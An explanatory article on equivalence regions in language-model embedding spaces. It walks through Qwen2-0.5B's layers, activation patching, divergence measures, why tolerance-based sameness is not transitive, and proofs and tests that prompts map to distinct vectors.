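# Equivalence regions in language-model embedding spaces

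## How a language model turns tokens into vectors and transforms them

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for each entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. It does this with arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers, here all of the same length. The model stores one vector for each vocabulary entry, and its embedding space is the set of all vectors of that length. The arithmetic also works on vectors the model doesn't store, and many different vectors lead to the same or nearly the same prediction. An equivalence region is a set of vectors whose outputs agree within a stated tolerance.

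Interest in these regions comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in this field often assign a meaning to a single vector or direction. If a model responds in much the same way to a whole neighbourhood of vectors, it may be better to describe the neighbourhood instead. Testing this requires knowing what the model does with a vector.

Qwen2-0.5B is small enough to follow step by step. Alibaba's Qwen team released it in 2024. It has half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), vectors of 896 coordinates, and 24 layers (Yang, Yang and colleagues, *Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024). The model is old, but its design is still in use. The next series, Qwen2.5, kept the architecture (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024), and *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) uses the half-billion-parameter version of that series in experiments on training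 models from scratch.

### From text to token vectors

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, each of which has a number in the vocabulary. It usually gives common words their own token and splits rarer words into several. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use the example "Thanks for all the", whose four tokens might have the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

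Next comes a lookup. The embedding table $E$ holds one row of 896 numbers for each token, and the model copies out rows 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. If $w_i$ is the number of the token at position $i$, the token vector at that position is

$$x_i^0 = E[w_i]$$

where the superscript 0 means that no layer has acted on the vector yet. Token 5 gives the same vector in every text. Some models add a second vector here to mark the position. Qwen2 brings position in later, inside the attention step, so the vector that enters its first layer depends on the token and on nothing else.

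Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, writes the lookup and the layers as two functions, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{lookup}: \{1, \ldots, V\} \to \mathbb{R}^{d} \qquad\qquad \text{layers}: \mathbb{R}^{n \times d} \to \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}$$

The lookup accepts only whole numbers from a finite list, but the layers accept any table of real numbers with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, even if the rows don't come from $E$. A non-token vector is a vector of length $d$ that isn't a row of $E$. The layers apply the same formulas to it as to a token vector.

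### What the layers do

Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the model in these terms, and the description has become standard. Every layer adds two vectors to the stream, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block (also called an MLP):

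$$m_i^l = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l\big(N(x_1^{l-1}), \ldots, N(x_i^{l-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^l = m_i^l + \text{FFN}^l\big(N(m_i^l)\big)$$

Here $l$ is the layer number and $N$ is a rescaling step. An activation is the value of the stream at one position and layer for a given input. Because the blocks only add to the stream, an activation is the token vector plus all the updates so far. Consequently, the residual stream is the only channel through which components in different layers and positions can affect one another, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a proposition. Replacing the stream at one position and layer therefore replaces everything that later layers receive from that position at that depth, but those layers still draw on the streams at other positions.

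The rescaling step $N$ is normalisation. Qwen2 uses a kind called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root of the mean of its squared coordinates:

$$N(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The vector $g$ holds one learned multiplier per coordinate, $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every multiplier is 1, the vector (3, 4) has a mean square of 12.5, and dividing by the square root, 3.54, gives (0.85, 1.13). The vector (6, 8) gives the same result, apart from the tiny effect of $\varepsilon$. The block therefore receives the vector's direction but not its length. Length still matters to the whole model because the block adds its update to the vector from before rescaling, and the same update changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Many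 earlier models instead use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before dividing, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the block's input either.

Attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies each normalised vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights:

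$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{r \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_k})} \qquad\qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1, so the head's output is a weighted average of values. The matrix $W_O$ then converts this average back to 896 coordinates. Each layer of Qwen2-0.5B has 14 such heads, with queries and keys of length $d_k = 64$, and the attention block adds up their outputs. The model accounts for position by rotating queries and keys by angles that grow with their place in the text, so the comparison between a query and a key depends on how far apart their tokens are.

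The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In the general form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a curved function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Qwen2 uses a variant with gates:

$$\text{FFN}(z) = \big(s(z W_{\text{gate}}) \odot z W_{\text{up}}\big) W_{\text{down}}, \qquad s(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

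The first two matrices expand the vector from 896 numbers to 4,864. The function $s(t)$ is close to zero when $t$ is strongly negative and close to $t$ when $t$ is strongly positive, so each of the 4,864 gates lets its number through or nearly blocks it. The last matrix reduces the result to 896 numbers again.

### From the last vector to a prediction

After layer 24 the model normalises the stream at the final position once more and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary entry:

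$$u = N(x_n^{24})\, W_U \qquad\qquad p_t = \frac{\exp(u_t)}{\sum_s \exp(u_s)}$$

The numbers in $u$ are scores called logits. The second formula, the softmax, turns them into the next-token distribution. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For "Thanks for all the", one entry in the distribution is the probability that the next token is "fish".

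Qwen2-0.5B also uses its embedding table, transposed, as its output matrix, so a token's logit is the dot product of the final normalised vector with that token's vector in the table. At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token, according to Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. By the last layer, the stream has changed so that, once it is normalised, a single multiplication by the table gives the prediction of the next token.

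### Swapping an activation and measuring the effect

Activation patching is the basic experiment on equivalence regions. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt, replaces one activation with a chosen vector, and lets the remaining layers run. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) writes this as a function $F_p(X)$. The vector $X$ replaces the activation after the first layer, at the last position of prompt $p$, and $F_p(X)$ is the last layer's output vector. One of the paper's prompts is "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet". If the last word is "in" instead, the top prediction is "a". The vector patched into a run on the first prompt can be the activation from the second prompt, any point on the line between the two activations, or a vector that no prompt produces.

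A patch can also alter only part of an activation. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Anthropic's paper, describes how researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped the component of the activations that stood for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Ferrando and colleagues note that the inserted vector can also be an average over many prompts, a vector of zeros, or the result of running the model on an input with random noise added. They warn that zeros and noise can produce activations unlike those the model normally works with, so the result may reveal little about ordinary use. This concern applies to much of the evidence on equivalence regions, because mapping a region usually involves inserting vectors that no known text has produced.

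In a toy model, an activation has two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the vocabulary consists of "quiet" and "dark". The remaining layers give "quiet" the logit $h_1^2$ and "dark" the logit $2h_2$. If the prompt's own activation is (2, 1), the logits are 4 and 2, and the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. Patching in (1, 2) gives logits of 1 and 4 and probabilities of 0.047 and 0.953, so the prediction changes from "quiet" to "dark".

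To put a number on such a change, researchers often use the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from a reference distribution $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

In the toy model this is $0.881 \ln(0.881/0.047) + 0.119 \ln(0.119/0.953)$, or about 2.33. The measure is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. It is not symmetric, and the same pair gives 1.84 when the patched run is the reference, so a reported value means little without its reference. Other measures are also common. Ferrando and colleagues mention differences between logits or between probabilities, and Janiak and colleagues mostly use the straight-line distance between final-layer vectors.

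Patching tests one vector at a time. The Jacobian describes all small changes at once. It is the matrix of derivatives, with one row for each output coordinate and one column for each input coordinate. For the toy logits at (2, 1) it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2h_1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising $h_1$ by 0.1 should therefore raise the first logit by 0.4, and the true increase is 0.41. The approximation gets worse over longer distances. For the jump to (1, 2), the Jacobian gives predicted logits of 0 and 4, but the true logits are 1 and 4.

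Even in the toy model, the effect of a step depends heavily on its direction. A step of (0.1, 0.2) from (2, 1) raises both logits by about 0.4, so their difference hardly changes. The probability of "quiet" goes from 0.881 to 0.882, and the KL divergence is about 0.000005. An equally long step of (0.1, −0.2) from the same point raises that probability to 0.943, with a KL divergence of 0.028, more than five thousand times as large.

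In Qwen2-0.5B, the Jacobian from one activation to the final-layer vector at the same position has 896 × 896 entries, a little over 800,000. A change at one position also spreads to every later position through attention, and each later position has its own Jacobian. All of these Jacobians depend on the prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages such matrices over a thousand prompts to find effects that hold across contexts, rather than to describe the region around one activation in one text.

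### How many vectors there are

Janiak and colleagues list the vocabulary size of Qwen2-0.5B as 151,936, which is the number of rows in the embedding table. Yang and colleagues count 151,646 tokens (151,643 regular and 3 control) and attribute the table's larger size to distributed training. The lookup can return at most 151,936 different vectors, and 290 of the rows belong to no token.

By comparison, the layers can take a vast number of different vectors as input. The released model stores its numbers in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 patterns per coordinate, so a vector of 896 coordinates has $65{,}536^{896} = 2^{14{,}336}$ possible bit patterns, or about $10^{4315}$. Excluding every vector that contains infinity or "not a number" leaves about $10^{4314}$. The layers' formulas are defined for all of these, though the most extreme values can overflow during the computation. Far fewer of them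 may produce outputs that anyone could tell apart.

The embedding table limits the possible vectors only at the input to the first layer. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" could still refer to the chicken or the road. The token vector for "it" is the same here as in any other sentence. After attention, the activation at "it" contains information from "chicken", "road" and the other words before it, and a different opening would have produced a different vector. There are about $6 \times 10^{51}$ possible ten-token sequences, and each may produce a different activation at the last position. Even the full set of possible prompts, however, need not reach every part of the space.

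What an experiment tests therefore depends on where it inserts the vector. At the input, ordinary text supplies only rows of the table, so a model trained on text has never received any other vector there. After the first layer, vectors normally match no row, but an inserted vector may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the text.

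## What it means for a model to treat two vectors as the same

A model treats two vectors as the same if replacing one with the other changes its output little or not at all. This leaves four things open: where the vector goes in, what text surrounds it, which output the experimenter compares, and how much difference to tolerate. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, cover the text and the output. They call two inputs computationally equivalent if a chosen output is exactly equal in every context from a stated set. Adding an insertion point and a tolerance gives a definition for vectors:

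$$x \approx x' \iff D\big(O_{s,c}(x),\; O_{s,c}(x')\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Here $s$ is the insertion point (a layer and a position), $C$ is the set of surrounding texts, and $O_{s,c}(x)$ is the output when $x$ replaces the activation at $s$ in text $c$. The function $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The model's parameters stay fixed, since further training can give different effects to vectors that used to have the same effect.

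In their patching experiments, Janiak and colleagues fix the first three choices but set no tolerance. They measure how far the output has moved at 50 evenly spaced points between two activations and look for flat stretches in the curve. This shows where the output changes quickly, but deciding whether two particular vectors count as the same requires adding a threshold.

Whether two vectors count as the same can also depend on the measure $D$. KL divergence is asymmetric, and for the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) in the previous section's toy model it is 1.84 in one direction and 2.33 in the other. With a tolerance of 2, they count as the same only in the first direction. The safest approach is therefore to name a reference vector $x_0$ and define its equivalence region as every $x$ whose output lies within $\varepsilon$ of the output for $x_0$.

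### Which output to compare

Five outputs are common candidates, listed here roughly from the loosest test to the strictest.

| Output compared | Two vectors pass if |
|---|---|
| Most probable next token | the same token has the highest logit |
| Next-token distribution | every token has the same probability |
| Greedy continuation of $n$ tokens | the model writes the same $n$ tokens when it always picks the most probable one |
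| Distribution over all continuations | every possible continuation has the same probability |
| Behaviour in every context | the distributions over continuations agree whatever text surrounds the vector |

Two vectors can share a next-token distribution but differ in their greedy continuations, or the reverse, so neither criterion is stricter than the other. Each implies the same most probable next token (ties aside), and agreement on all continuations implies both.

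Grouping vectors by their most probable next token divides the final-layer space into next-token cells. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows these cells on a plane through the final-layer space of Qwen2-0.5B. The plane passes through the last vectors of "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future", which lie in the cells for "jumps", "www" and the comma, respectively. Vectors in the same cell can give its token different probabilities. In the toy model, "quiet" is the most probable token for both (2, 1) and (3, 1), but its probability is 0.881 for the first and 0.999 for the second, so the two vectors pass the test on the most probable token and fail the test on the distribution.

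Two vectors can give the same distribution for the next token but different distributions for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Someone who starts reading partway through has to infer the source's place in the cycle. Their belief can be written as a vector of the probabilities that the next digit is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. After "01" the vector is (0, 0, 1), because those must be the two fixed digits and the random one comes next. After "10" it is (½, ½, 0), because either digit is equally likely to have been the random one. Both vectors make the next digit 0 or 1 with equal probability. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but is 1 with probability ¾ in the second.

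Shai and colleagues also trained a small transformer on a source that emits two random digits, then a third that depends on whether they differ. An ideal reader passes through 36 states of knowledge, many of which share a next-token distribution. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore distinguished states that a next-token test would treat as the same. The researchers could recover this structure from all layers combined, but not from the final layer alone.

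The next-token tests and the longer tests agree at the final layer because no attention head reads the stream after it, so a vector inserted there directly affects only the next token. Two such vectors with the same next-token distribution therefore have the same distribution over all continuations, and two in the same cell have the same greedy continuation at any length. At earlier layers, later positions can read the inserted vector through attention, so the longer tests may separate vectors that the next-token tests don't.

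*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a game that shows how weak a next-token test can be. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. Any two boards with no full column allow the same seven moves, even if one is nearly full and the other nearly empty. For one pair of boards, the shortest sequence that is legal on only one of them has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 still proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

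If the test compares greedy continuations, the result depends on $n$, the number of tokens compared. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 greedy runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The input vectors were the same in every run, but the server added numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it was handling, which changed the rounding. The first 102 tokens were identical in all runs. At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the runs eventually produced 80 different texts. Comparing a run from one group with a run from the other, the test passes at $n = 102$ and fails at $n = 103$.

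Two runs on the same input can diverge much more in models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changes in the number and type of processors and in batch size made the length of a response from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differ by up to 9,000 tokens. An experimenter should check how far two runs with the same vector diverge before attributing a late divergence to an inserted vector.

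Nobody can list every continuation, but sampling gives an estimate of how far two distributions over them differ. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, did this for whole prompts. They drew $n$ responses $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ from the model given the original prompt $p^*$ and computed

$$\hat D(p^* \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ln P(d_i \mid p^*) - \ln P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

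On Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, replacing the prompt "Describe the star formation process" with the paraphrase "What leads to the creation of new stars?" gave a divergence of 16.3 over whole responses. A garbled string found by optimisation gave only 4.4. These numbers aren't comparable with next-token divergences, because the divergence of a text is the sum of the expected divergences of its tokens. For example, 200 tokens that contribute 0.02 each add up to 4. A tolerance for whole responses therefore has to depend on their length.

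Even perfect agreement in one context guarantees nothing about another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a small example with activations of four coordinates. The context contributes a number $v$, and the scores of three classes are

$$A = h_1 + h_2 + 0.5\,h_3 \qquad B = 0.25 \qquad C = h_3 + h_4 + v - 1$$

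In Grant and colleagues' network, the vector (0.25, 0, 0, 0) arises naturally, while (0, 0, 0.5, 0) arises only from an intervention. With $v = 0$, both vectors give classes A and B a score of 0.25 each and C a lower score. Ties go to the earlier class, so the prediction is A for both. With $v = 1$, the natural vector still produces A, but the other gives C a score of 0.5, which changes the prediction. Grant and colleagues note that checking all possible contexts is infeasible. Experiments can find a context in which two vectors differ, but showing that they are the same in every context requires a proof.

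### Why a tolerance doesn't divide the space into classes

An equivalence relation has three properties: everything is equivalent to itself, the order of a pair doesn't matter, and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. The last property is transitivity, and a relation with all three sorts everything into classes that don't overlap. Sameness within a tolerance isn't transitive. Suppose that three vectors lead to these next-token distributions:

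| Vector | "quiet" | "dark" | "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Let $D$ be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It is 0.08 between A and B, 0.08 between B and C, and 0.15 between A and C. With a tolerance of 0.10, A counts as the same as B and B counts as the same as C, but A doesn't count as the same as C. The region around B therefore contains all three vectors, while the region around A excludes C. Because regions around different reference vectors can overlap, the number of regions is undefined without a further rule.

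One such rule is exact equality, which is always transitive. It can be too strict to be useful for full distributions, because the smallest difference separates two vectors. It works better with a coarse output, such as the most probable token. All three vectors here predict "quiet", so under that rule they share a class. Rounding also makes an output coarse, but it creates arbitrary borders. If the experimenter rounds probabilities to one decimal, 0.549 and 0.551 fall into different classes, while 0.551 and 0.649 share one. Meyer and colleagues round the input instead. They assume that the model's output is constant within each small cube of a grid, and they acknowledge that the numbers a computer can store are not evenly spaced like the grid.

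We can also treat two vectors as the same if a chain of small steps connects them. This puts A, B and C in the same set, but the tolerance no longer limits the differences within a set. Thirteen steps of 0.08 are enough to get from a distribution that is certain of "quiet" to one that is certain of "dark". In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) avoid this drift by treating two vectors as the same only if a curve of constant output connects them. However, two vectors with exactly the same output then count as different if no such curve exists.

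Clustering algorithms assign each sampled vector to one group, but the groups depend on the algorithm and the sample. For example, an algorithm that keeps all members of a group within 0.10 of each other can pair B with A or with C. B is 0.08 from both, so the data give no reason to prefer either grouping.

Packing and covering numbers count representatives instead of separate classes. The packing number is the largest number of outputs that all lie more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Here it is 2, because A and C are far enough apart but B is too close to both. The covering number is the smallest number of outputs needed to have one within $\varepsilon$ of every output. Here it is 1, because B is within $\varepsilon$ of both A and C. For any symmetric distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, the packing number lies between the covering number at $\varepsilon$ and the covering number at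 $\varepsilon/2$. For counting, this is the best of the remedies, because it keeps the stated tolerance and needs no borders between classes. If the question is only whether a vector acts like a given reference, the region around that reference is enough and transitivity doesn't matter.

### Regions without limits and regions in pieces

The toy model also shows that a region's shape depends on which output the experimenter compares. The model's next-token distribution depends only on $h_1^2 - 2h_2$, which is 2 at the point (2, 1). Every point on the parabola $h_2 = h_1^2/2 - 1$ gives the same value, including (−2, 1), (0, −1) and (10, 49), so the equivalence class is an unbounded curve. If the experimenter compares logits instead of probabilities, both $h_1^2 = 4$ and $h_2 = 1$ must hold, and only (2, 1) and (−2, 1) remain. With a tolerance of 0.5 on each logit, these points grow into two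 small, separate patches.

In real models, normalisation means that only a vector's direction at the final layer decides which token is most probable, so a next-token cell extends outwards without limit. Meyer and colleagues cut the cells off at a fixed radius because real activations don't go beyond it. Each cell is also in one piece, because it is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each other token.

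At earlier layers, a vector's length matters, but less as it grows. If an experimenter inserts $\lambda x$ at the last position, the final vector there is $\lambda x + u$, where $u$ is the sum of all later updates. Every block receives a normalised vector, so $u$ can't exceed a fixed size, however large $\lambda$ becomes. The final direction therefore approaches that of $x$, and the output converges. For any tolerance above zero, all vectors beyond some point on the ray belong to one region, at least until the numbers become too large for the computer to store. This argument depends on normalisation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports that in InceptionV1, an image classifier with a different design, enlarging the activations for a picture of a cougar changed the prediction to cheetah.

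An equivalence region can have separate pieces because a nonlinear function can give the same result for several inputs, as squaring a coordinate does in the toy model. Separate pieces are harder to find in a real model. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained single input vectors from which a frozen model reproduces a whole text, up to 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors for the same text often ended up far apart when training began from different random starting points, and points on the straight line between them reproduced the text badly. The region could have separate pieces, or it could be connected but curved. In the toy model, the probability of "quiet" drops from 0.881 to 0.119 at (0, 1), on the straight line from (2, 1) to (−2, 1), but stays at 0.881 along the parabola that connects the same two points.

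Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found such curves in a similar experiment. They used two trained vectors, one of them repeated, to make a frozen model output a whole text in a single pass. They compared ten solutions for each of five texts, and again the straight lines between solutions failed. Curves with a single bend worked, and they were at most 1.2 times as long as the straight lines. The solutions therefore form a connected set, although not a convex one. Kuratov and colleagues had the model generate one token at a time, so their solutions may still lie in separate pieces. Testing a sample of paths can't prove that they do, because a proof would have to rule out every path.

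### Clusters, polytopes and data manifolds

A cluster is a group of vectors that lie close together, regardless of their effect on the model's output. *CoRoVA* (2025), a paper on code completion, aimed to train a small network to produce vectors like those of Kuratov and colleagues. It found that the same text could correspond to widely separated vectors, and that slightly changing one vector often made the model reconstruct a completely different text. In Mezentsev and Oseledets's setting, however, solutions for the same text were almost always closer to each other than to solutions for other texts. Clusters and equivalence regions can therefore coincide, but only testing the output can show whether they do.

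*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts neighbourhoods of nearby representations with "linguistic equivalence classes", such as sets of sentences that share a meaning or a syntactic form. The members of a linguistic class don't have to be near each other in the model's space. They also don't have to produce the same output, so a linguistic class isn't an equivalence region.

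Black and colleagues describe polytopes in networks that use the function $\max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron splits the input space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off, and together these splits divide the space into polytopes. Within each polytope, the network multiplies the input by a single matrix and adds a constant. Vectors in the same polytope therefore go through the same formula, but they can give different results. For example, the network $\max(0, t) + \max(0, -t)$, which computes the absolute value of $t$, has two polytopes. Different points in the same polytope have different outputs, but 1 and −1 have the same output even though they lie in different polytopes.

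Qwen2's gates follow a smooth curve, so its polytopes have no sharp borders, but recording the sign of each gate approximates them. Stable regions seem to be far larger than these approximate polytopes, since Janiak and colleagues usually crossed only one stable-region boundary on a line where hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign.

A data manifold is the set, often thin and curved, on which the activations from real text lie. An equivalence region is defined by the model's output, so it can extend far beyond the manifold, and two points on the manifold can have very different outputs. Patching easily produces vectors off the manifold, as Grant and colleagues prove for a case in which the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the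 disc. Leaving the disc may or may not change the output.

Janiak and colleagues describe real activations as lying close to a hypersphere, the surface of a ball in many dimensions, and expect most straight lines between activations to stay near it. This holds only if the activations point in fairly similar directions, because the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 0.71 times as long as either vector.

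*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that real activations lie in distinct basins towards which the layers pull nearby vectors, and that this distinguishes them even from synthetic activations with a similar distribution. If the layers pull two vectors together, the model may produce similar outputs for both, which would make the basin part of an equivalence region. But basins describe how vectors move through the layers, so an experimenter still has to compare outputs to find out whether vectors in the same basin have the same effect.

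## When different inputs give exactly the same result

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that language models almost surely give different final vectors for different prompts. A map that never sends two different inputs to the same output is called injective. This result is compatible with the toy model, where a whole parabola of vectors leads to the same next-token distribution, because the theorem covers only vectors produced by token sequences. There are finitely many token sequences up to a given length, so a curve or surface of equivalent vectors can pass between all the points they produce.

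### The argument for injectivity

Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final vector at the last position of prompt $s$, before the last normalisation, in a model whose parameters are $\theta$. The theorem is that after any finite number $T$ of training steps, with probability one over the random starting parameters,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

The proof fixes two prompts and asks which parameters would make them collide. These are the parameters for which the following function is zero:

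$$h(\theta) = \| r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \|^2$$

Its first premise is that the layers are real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series. Polynomials, exponentials and the curve $s(t)$ in Qwen2's gates are real-analytic, as is normalisation when $\varepsilon$ is positive. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $\theta_1^2 - \theta_2$ is zero only on a parabola, which has no area. The function $\max(0, t)$ isn't real-analytic, because it is zero for every negative $t$ but not zero everywhere, so the proof doesn't cover networks that use it. Nikolaou and colleagues checked the feed-forward blocks of 18 well-known models and found that all of them use real-analytic functions.

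The remaining step is to show that $h$ isn't zero everywhere, and one parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough. If the prompts differ at the last position, the setting switches off every layer, so the final vector is just the last token's vector plus a vector for its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head makes the last position attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ.

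The second premise is that the starting parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. A draw from such a distribution has zero probability of landing in a set with zero volume. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero.

The third premise is that training preserves the density. A gradient step with step size $\eta$ replaces $\theta$ by $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss. In principle, this could ruin everything. With one parameter, the loss $\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 1, every starting value moves to 0. With a step size of 0.1, each value is multiplied by 0.9, and the distribution keeps its density. In general, a step can flatten volume only where the determinant of $I - \eta \nabla^2 L$ is zero. This determinant is also real-analytic, so one point where it isn't zero settles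 the matter. With all parameters at zero, it equals

$$\left(1 - \eta^2 \|w\|^2\right)^d$$

where $w$ is the difference between the uniform distribution over tokens and the training target. The length of $w$ is below 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1. The density therefore survives each step, including steps on small batches of data.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam. He notes that the proof doesn't cover clipped gradients or low-precision updates. Developers of large models commonly use both, so the theorem describes an idealised version of their training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely have different next-token distributions as well as different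 final vectors.

The proof also assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token vector. Qwen2 doesn't do this, so some of its prompts must collide. Its tokeniser makes each digit a token and adds no start token, so the prompt "7" is one token and "77" is the same token twice. In the first layer, both positions of "77" hold the same vector and therefore have the same value $v$. Rotating the queries and keys changes the attention weights, but the weights add up to 1, so the weighted average is always $v$. Both positions therefore receive the same update in this layer and in every later one. In exact arithmetic, "7" and "77" have the same final vector for every choice of parameters. Von Strauss's version of the theorem allows for this, since it states that a layer is injective either for almost all parameters or for none. A start token removes this exception, because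 the last position then averages two different values, with weights that depend on the number of sevens.

### Collision tests and prompt recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two other collections of text and a collection of Python code, and compared the vectors at the last position for all pairs, about 5 billion per model. A pair counted as a collision if every coordinate agreed to within a relative tolerance of $10^{-5}$, and their plots mark a distance of $10^{-6}$ as the threshold. They found no collisions at any layer they tested. The smallest distances were:

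| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (2024), 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |
| Phi-4-mini (2025) | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |

The paper is inconsistent about Llama-3.1-8B, since another table gives the smallest distance at the last layer as 1.274. Both values are far above the threshold.

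In a second test, the researchers took the ten prompts with the smallest distances, where a collision seemed most likely, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They again report no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small (2019) and Gemma-3-1B (2025). That figure fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which gives 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give only about 12.6 billion pairs in total.

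Storing the weights less precisely produced no collisions either. The smallest distance at the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.274 to 2.281 with 4-bit weights and to 6.597 with 8-bit weights. Distances also grow when vectors get longer, so this increase doesn't necessarily mean that prompts became easier to tell apart. Rounded weights lie on a grid instead of following a density, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and the evidence here comes from the test.

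If no two prompts share a vector, we should be able to work out a prompt from its vectors. The SIPIT algorithm does this using one layer's activations at every position. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, this takes at most about a million trials, compared with $50{,}257^{20}$ possible prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

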